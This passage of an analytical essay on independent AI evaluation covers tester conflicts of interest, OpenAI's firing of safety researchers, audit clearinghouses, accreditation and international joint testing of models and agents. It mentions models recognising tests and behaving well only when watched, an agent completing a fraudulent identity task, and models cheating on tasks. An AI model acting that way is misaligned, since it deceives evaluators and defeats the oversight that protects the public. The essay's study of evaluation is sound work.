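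A developer can have considerable influence over an evaluation without paying a fee. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

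For-profit testers also have ties to investors. Vals AI, which tests how well models do tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. Outside investment can make a young firm less dependent on any one client, but it can also create a conflict of interest if an investor owns shares in a developer whose models the firm ranks.

Scale AI has a conflict of interest. In 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. The deal doesn't show that Scale has favoured Meta, but a rival that suspected bias in DualChem, Scale's chemistry benchmark, could not check its questions, because they are private.

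A developer may also try to buy its tester. OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, one of the four organisations it chose as assessors in November, according to a report in The Information that thezvi discusses. Goodfire reportedly refused. A tester that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason not to upset the developer.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for embedded evaluators. NPR reports that another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and that the two companies' press releases on the evaluation did not mention the possible conflict. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. An unfavorable report could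 similarly endanger Accenture's other income. But Anthropic already has other evaluators, including METR, who could contradict an overly favorable report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even an unpaid tester depends on the company's employees being willing to talk to it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

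Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

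OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in the Financial Express, quotes the statement, which doesn't specify what the three researchers did wrong.

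The Wall Street Journal initially reported that the researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. That report did not name the organisation or connect the dismissals to METR's investigation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

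Contacts with outside testers probably played some part in the dismissals. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so it is unclear whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule or the company used the rule as a pretext. Korbak feared that OpenAI would pull back from METR, but the two signed a new agreement in November. The effect on other employees may last longer. Someone who knows of a problem but isn't sure what they may tell an evaluator now has a good reason to say nothing.

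### Rotation and donations

Rotation limits how long a laboratory can work for one client. In the example above, a laboratory in the first year of a three-year limit could expect at most two more years of profit from the client, worth about $190,000 on average. A harsh report would then cost it about $57,000 instead of $300,000.

But Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same factory, and false reports were common anyway. An auditor that lost one factory to the limit could use its reputation for leniency to win another. After Enron collapsed, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress declined. Rotation would also be difficult in frontier testing, because there are few testers and a new laboratory would have to learn each developer's systems from the beginning. METR misunderstood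 part of the Hugging Face break-in until its third visit.

A laboratory funded by donations doesn't have to charge the companies it tests. METR's $71 million could pay for about 118 basic audits at $600,000 each, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate. That is plenty for a handful of frontier developers, but donors have little reason to pay for testing a hotel's chatbot.

Donors can also influence a laboratory, because they have opinions and can stop giving. METR's mission is to warn of catastrophic risks from AI, and an alarming report might help it raise money from people who already worry about those risks. This is a weaker incentive than a developer's fee, because donors don't control access to the models. Still, METR should publish its methods in enough detail for sceptics to check its alarming findings as well as its reassuring ones.

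### The right to publish

A tester that can publish freely can show readers that it was strict, and the developer can't suppress its findings. Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 show that its testers had much less freedom. Testers needed written approval before publishing, their results from an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and the contract terms were also confidential.

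OpenAI's newer agreement with Apollo Research is better because readers will at least know that something is missing. Apollo can explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. It can also report that OpenAI refused to confirm something an employee said, and how that limits its findings.

A laboratory that is free to publish its findings can still want developers to invite it back. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI, according to Reuters. They stood by their findings, but said they had also considered the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. That worry is sensible, but it means that two nonprofits, one of which had refused payment, took developers' reactions into account when wording the report.

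### What the researchers' letter asks for

In September 2026 more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for outside evaluation. They want evaluators to control their own findings, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and be protected from retaliation. They also want each company to admit several evaluation groups and give every group the same access its own safety staff have.

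Giving several laboratories the same access to a model would discourage leniency most, because each would know that another might report a fault it had played down. This would work like a back-check, but no central body would have to organise it. It would fail if the laboratories depended on the same developer for most of their income, since they would all then gain from being lenient.

The letter can't force a developer to accept its conditions. Protection from retaliation is especially hard to secure by a voluntary promise, because a company that doesn't renew a contract rarely has to explain why. Evaluators could refuse to work for any company that rejects the conditions, but a developer could then hire a less demanding evaluator.

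### A clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a system that resembles Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, assign them to developers that opt in, and pay for the audits with fees it collects from those developers.

In the invented example, this would remove most of the $300,000 loss, because the developer could no longer replace a strict laboratory with a lenient one. The results from Gujarat suggest that the clearinghouse should also add back-checks to raise the chance of exposure. Cost is not a serious obstacle, since ten basic audits a year at $600,000 each would total $6 million.

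Assigning testers is harder when each one is a specialist. A clearinghouse can't send a biology laboratory to test a model's hacking ability, and if only two laboratories are qualified, the developer can guess which one will come. The developer could also try to please both with other contracts, so the clearinghouse would need rules on outside work. Developers would also worry about admitting a laboratory they hadn't chosen. Common security rules for all accredited laboratories would partly address that worry.

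The opt-in fee is a bigger weakness. A developer unhappy with its assigned auditors could leave the pool and stop paying, so the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep large developers content. This would shift some of the pressure from the auditors to the clearinghouse that pays them. Anthropic says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but it pays Accenture itself because it considers the work urgent. It is hard to test a company's support for pooled funding as long as the company can leave the pool freely.

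Congress could require the largest developers to pay, but the clearinghouse would then have to be independent of the government too. Garcia and Siegel Singh want Congress to strengthen oversight of private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A federal clearinghouse could face the same political pressure, and the White House has already told CAISSI to stop publishing its assessments. Fixed terms for the clearinghouse's leaders might help, but the courts may strike them down. Assigning qualified auditors by lottery and publishing every draw would be safer, because an official who wanted a lenient auditor for a favoured company would have to break the rule publicly.

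## Whether accreditation shows that an AI test can be trusted

Before auditors can be chosen by lottery, someone has to decide which ones are qualified, and accreditation is how that is done. Accreditation works well when experts agree on what a test measures and how to run it, which is so far true of few AI tests. Chemists, for example, agree on what lead is and how to measure it in drinking water, so assessors can check that a laboratory follows the method and gets the right answer.

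### Validity and reproducibility

A test is valid if it measures the risk that the people reading its results care about. It is reproducible if another competent laboratory would get about the same result for the same system.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test whose validity was doubtful. Public institutes gave AI agents tasks involving fraud or private information and counted how often the agents behaved safely. One task told the agent to invent an identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so, but added that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly", so it had apparently noticed that the situation wasn't real. This was counted as a failure, but it is unclear whether the agent would have done the same for a real fraudster.

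The scoring also counted some incompetence as danger. In one group of harmless tasks, an agent that couldn't get its tools to work failed the safety test. Tool failures affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English, and the test itself caused some of them. For example, its imitation GitHub search tool rejected a search format that works on the real site. An accredited laboratory could run this test exactly as written and still mislead anyone who took the pass rate as a measure of safety.

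### Three institutes test one model

The nearest thing to proficiency testing in AI is a series of three exercises by an international network of public AI institutes. The first, in October and November 2024, was the only one in which several institutes ran the same tests on the same model and compared their scores. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The institutes wanted to learn about the testing, so they used public benchmarks that were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

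| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

GSM8K is among the most clear-cut AI tests because each problem has one right answer, but Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes compared their code and the model's answers and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how much reasoning the model could write. A limit that is too low can cut the model off before it reaches its answer. After the institutes corrected for these differences, the Singaporean and American scores almost matched. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, which is more than their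 stated margins of error can explain. The American and Singaporean institutes had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts, so the gap may come from the British institute using different ones.

Three institutes tested the same model on SQuAD2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with completeness, differed by up to 9.4 points, although nobody had made a mistake. The American institute refined its instructions and told the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave basic instructions. If a contract had required a score of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the other two.

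The right instructions to give a model in a test depend on the test's purpose. Someone worried about a dangerous ability wants to know the most that a skilled user can get the model to do. A shop wants to know how its chatbot performs with the shop's own instructions. A standard has to specify which instructions to use before anyone can expect laboratories to get matching results.

Proficiency tests often express each laboratory's result as a z-score:

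z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) / expected spread

A laboratory should look for a mistake if its z-score is above 3 or below −3. If the organisers had accepted 96% as the correct value for GSM8K, with an expected spread of 1 point, Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of −6.1, Britain's −1.2 and America's 0.4. The method would therefore have caught the real error, which was in Singapore's result. For SQuAD2.0, the organisers would have had to decide which instructions to use before they could accept any value as correct.

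The exercise was also less demanding than a proficiency test, in which laboratories submit their results before seeing anyone else's. The institutes' experts met every week and corrected their work together. Private laboratories didn't take part, and their results might have differed more.

### Testing agents together

The network's second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third exercise, on agents, was the largest and had two parts, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes.

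Singapore ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. France and Korea tried variations with other models and settings. Because one institute ran the main tests, this part compared graders rather than laboratories. Two language models and people from the participating institutes graded the agents' logs. The models disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. For instance, when a task told an agent to move money from stolen accounts, the models wrongly graded the request as harmless. The models were usually more lenient than the people, but they were stricter in Mandarin.

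A laboratory can use a reference set of answers marked by experts to correct for an automatic judge's errors, but the human graders in this exercise also disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A reference set can't settle a question like that unless somebody first writes a rule, and two laboratories may write different rules.

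In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on 119 hacking tasks. They agreed on common settings and then each changed different ones. Most of the changes mattered less than expected. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, made one model perform worse but not the other. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. These results are encouraging for standardising such tests, but the institutes tried only two models and a few variations, so they could easily have missed smaller effects.

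Agents are also inconsistent. Seah and colleagues report that, on the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but failed them in others. Two laboratories that tried each task once could therefore get different results on many of them without either making a mistake, though their average scores would be closer. Repeating the tasks helped up to about five attempts.

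The institutes found faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating a model is more worrying than overestimating it.

### What evaluation researchers doubt

Reuel, the Stanford researcher, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a whole application and then to several agents. "It's a mess," she said. The joint exercises support her view. Three institutes could resolve a disagreement over school mathematics tests by comparing code, but graders who read agents' logs disagreed about what counts as safe.

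Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results show much about a model outside the settings of the test. Better agreement between laboratories wouldn't fix this. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe somebody is watching. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, ten accredited laboratories could all get the same reassuring but wrong result and still score highly in proficiency testing.

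These researchers still see value in testing. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that test results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Researchers can base such a conclusion on many observations in different settings, which are stronger evidence than one laboratory's score.

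A valid test can also measure the wrong risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Accrediting the auditors would not have solved that problem, because the law determined what they had to check.

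According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT also worries that companies will capture the system, and that industry proposals concentrate on catastrophes and may overlook civil rights. Miranda Bogen, who heads CDT's AI Governance Lab, argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. In an earlier report, CDT (2025) asked assessors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the AI system they examined. These disclosures take little effort and would have explained most of the differences in the first joint exercise.

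### Standards for auditors and for tests

Standards for AI auditors are further along than standards for AI tests. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. BSI (2025) says the new standard is meant to prevent a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. BSI has a commercial interest because it sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but customers do need a way to compare auditors. Qualified auditors are scarce, and many of the British firms that offer AI assurance also develop AI.

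ISO/IEC 42006 helps with that choice but not with judging whether AI tests are valid, because a certifier can assess how a company manages its AI without testing the AI itself.

The Appia Foundation is meant to support assessment of the systems themselves. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced it on 17 June 2026. Appia will turn international standards into free, detailed criteria for assessing AI models, applications and processes. It divides the criteria into modules, so a company needs only those that fit its role. If the maker of a model shows that it meets the criteria in a module, companies that build on the model can reuse the evidence.

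A small company building on another firm's model could save a lot of money by reusing existing evidence about that model. Proof that the model's maker protects stored data may stay valid whoever builds on the model. An accuracy score is less likely to stay valid, because changing only the instructions shifted Llama's reading score by several points.

The Linux Foundation lists 13 member companies as Appia's backers. They are the AI developers OpenAI, Google and Microsoft; the manufacturers Siemens, Schneider Electric, Omron, Mitsubishi Electric and Ericsson; the chip designer Arm; the payments company Mastercard; and Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI. The announcement doesn't state what each contributes. Some of these companies make the models that others will assess with Appia's criteria, and no consumer or civil rights group is on the list. A developer that helps to write a test has an interest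 in one its own model can pass. Industry often writes technical standards because it has the expertise, and outsiders will be able to read Appia's criteria and object to weak ones. Appia would still be more credible if independent testers and the people whom AI systems affect had votes on the criteria.

### The Common Criteria laboratories

Governments have already tried using accredited private laboratories to test software that changes quickly. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and firewalls. The National Security Agency and NIST formed a partnership in 1997 to run the US scheme. From July 2002, federal agencies generally had to buy evaluated products for systems that handle classified information.

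The Government Accountability Office's *Information Assurance* (2006) describes how products were evaluated and certified. The seller wrote down what its product was supposed to protect against, then chose one of ten accredited laboratories and negotiated a price. After the laboratory evaluated the product, government validators reviewed the work and issued a certificate.

The scheme had benefits. Officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average, and six of the seven sellers GAO visited reported that evaluation had improved how they developed products. By February 2006, 22 countries had signed an agreement to recognise certificates up to a certain level, so a seller didn't need a separate evaluation in each country.

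Complaints about cost and delay began early. An evaluation could cost millions of dollars and take years, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry debate the value of Common Criteria* (2003). GAO found that sellers needed about six months on average just to prepare the documents. Sellers had often replaced a product by the time it was certified, and 10 of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products told GAO that the official list didn't have the latest versions. According to the network equipment maker Cisco, critics also complained that even a small change to a product could require an expensive new certification.

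Critics also objected that the laboratories spent their time on the wrong things. "You are testing the paperwork," the security expert Alan Paller said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007). The article reports that most products were evaluated at the lower levels, which covered documents and development processes and didn't require anyone to examine the software. The fixes that GAO counted suggest that Paller was exaggerating, but one laboratory had found faulty documentation in all 90 products it had evaluated, so paperwork took up much of the effort. A seller could also remove a faulty security feature from the evaluation instead of repairing it, and still get a certificate for the rest.

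A certificate meant only that a product met the seller's own claims, not that it was secure. Windows 2000 was certified, but Microsoft had issued more than 100 security patches for it by 2003. Eugene Spafford, a computer security researcher at Purdue University, considered the criteria very valuable but warned that certification "certainly does not guarantee that what you have is safe".

After nearly nine years, nobody knew how well the scheme worked. The laboratories knew which flaws they had found, but confidentiality agreements with sellers made it hard for officials to collect figures on them. GAO recommended publishing totals that wouldn't identify anyone. Singapore's sandbox, which also keeps results private, could follow this advice now by reporting how many serious faults its testers find and how many the deployers repair.

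NIST's *Evaluation Assurance Level* notes that the American scheme later replaced its general levels of assurance with protection profiles, each a set of requirements for one type of product. According to the technology supplier Black Box, the change came in 2013 and was meant to produce "achievable, repeatable, testable" results. An AI profile for customer-service chatbots could specify the kinds of hostile prompt, the number of attempts, the settings and the grading rules. The organisers would have to keep replacing the test questions so that developers couldn't train their models on them.

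### What an accreditation can state, and for how long

How much accreditation can vouch for depends on the kind of test.

| Kind of work | Would another laboratory agree? | What accreditation can vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with one right answer | Usually, if both use the same settings and scoring | The laboratory scores answers accurately |
| Free-text answers or agents' logs | Roughly, if both use the same grading rules | The laboratory applies its stated rules consistently and checks its automatic judge |
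| Red teaming | Often not, because testers differ in skill and invention | The staff have shown skill on practice systems and keep good records |
| Audit of how a company manages AI | Less reliably than on fixed questions, because auditors use judgement | The auditor is competent to assess management, which is not a test of the system |

Accreditation cannot guarantee that a system will behave in use as it did in the test. Assessors can ask a laboratory why it believes its method measures the risk, and they should refuse to accredit the method if the laboratory has no good answer. If a model may recognise that it is being tested, it is still uncertain whether the test measures the risk, and the scope of accreditation should include that caveat.

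The laboratory's accreditation and its test results also expire at different times. Singapore's 12-month period is reasonable for a laboratory's staff and procedures. A test method may stop working sooner, for instance if the questions leak or models learn to recognise the test, and the accreditation body should then remove it from the laboratory's accredited scope without waiting for renewal. A test result can lapse within days, as soon as the developer changes the model or the deployer rewrites its instructions.

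For the bank's chatbot, an accurate statement could be short: "Assessors have found this laboratory competent to measure wrong answers from English-language chatbots by the attached method. That finding is valid until next December. The test result applies to the version tested on 1 December, with the settings listed, and to questions like those in the sample."
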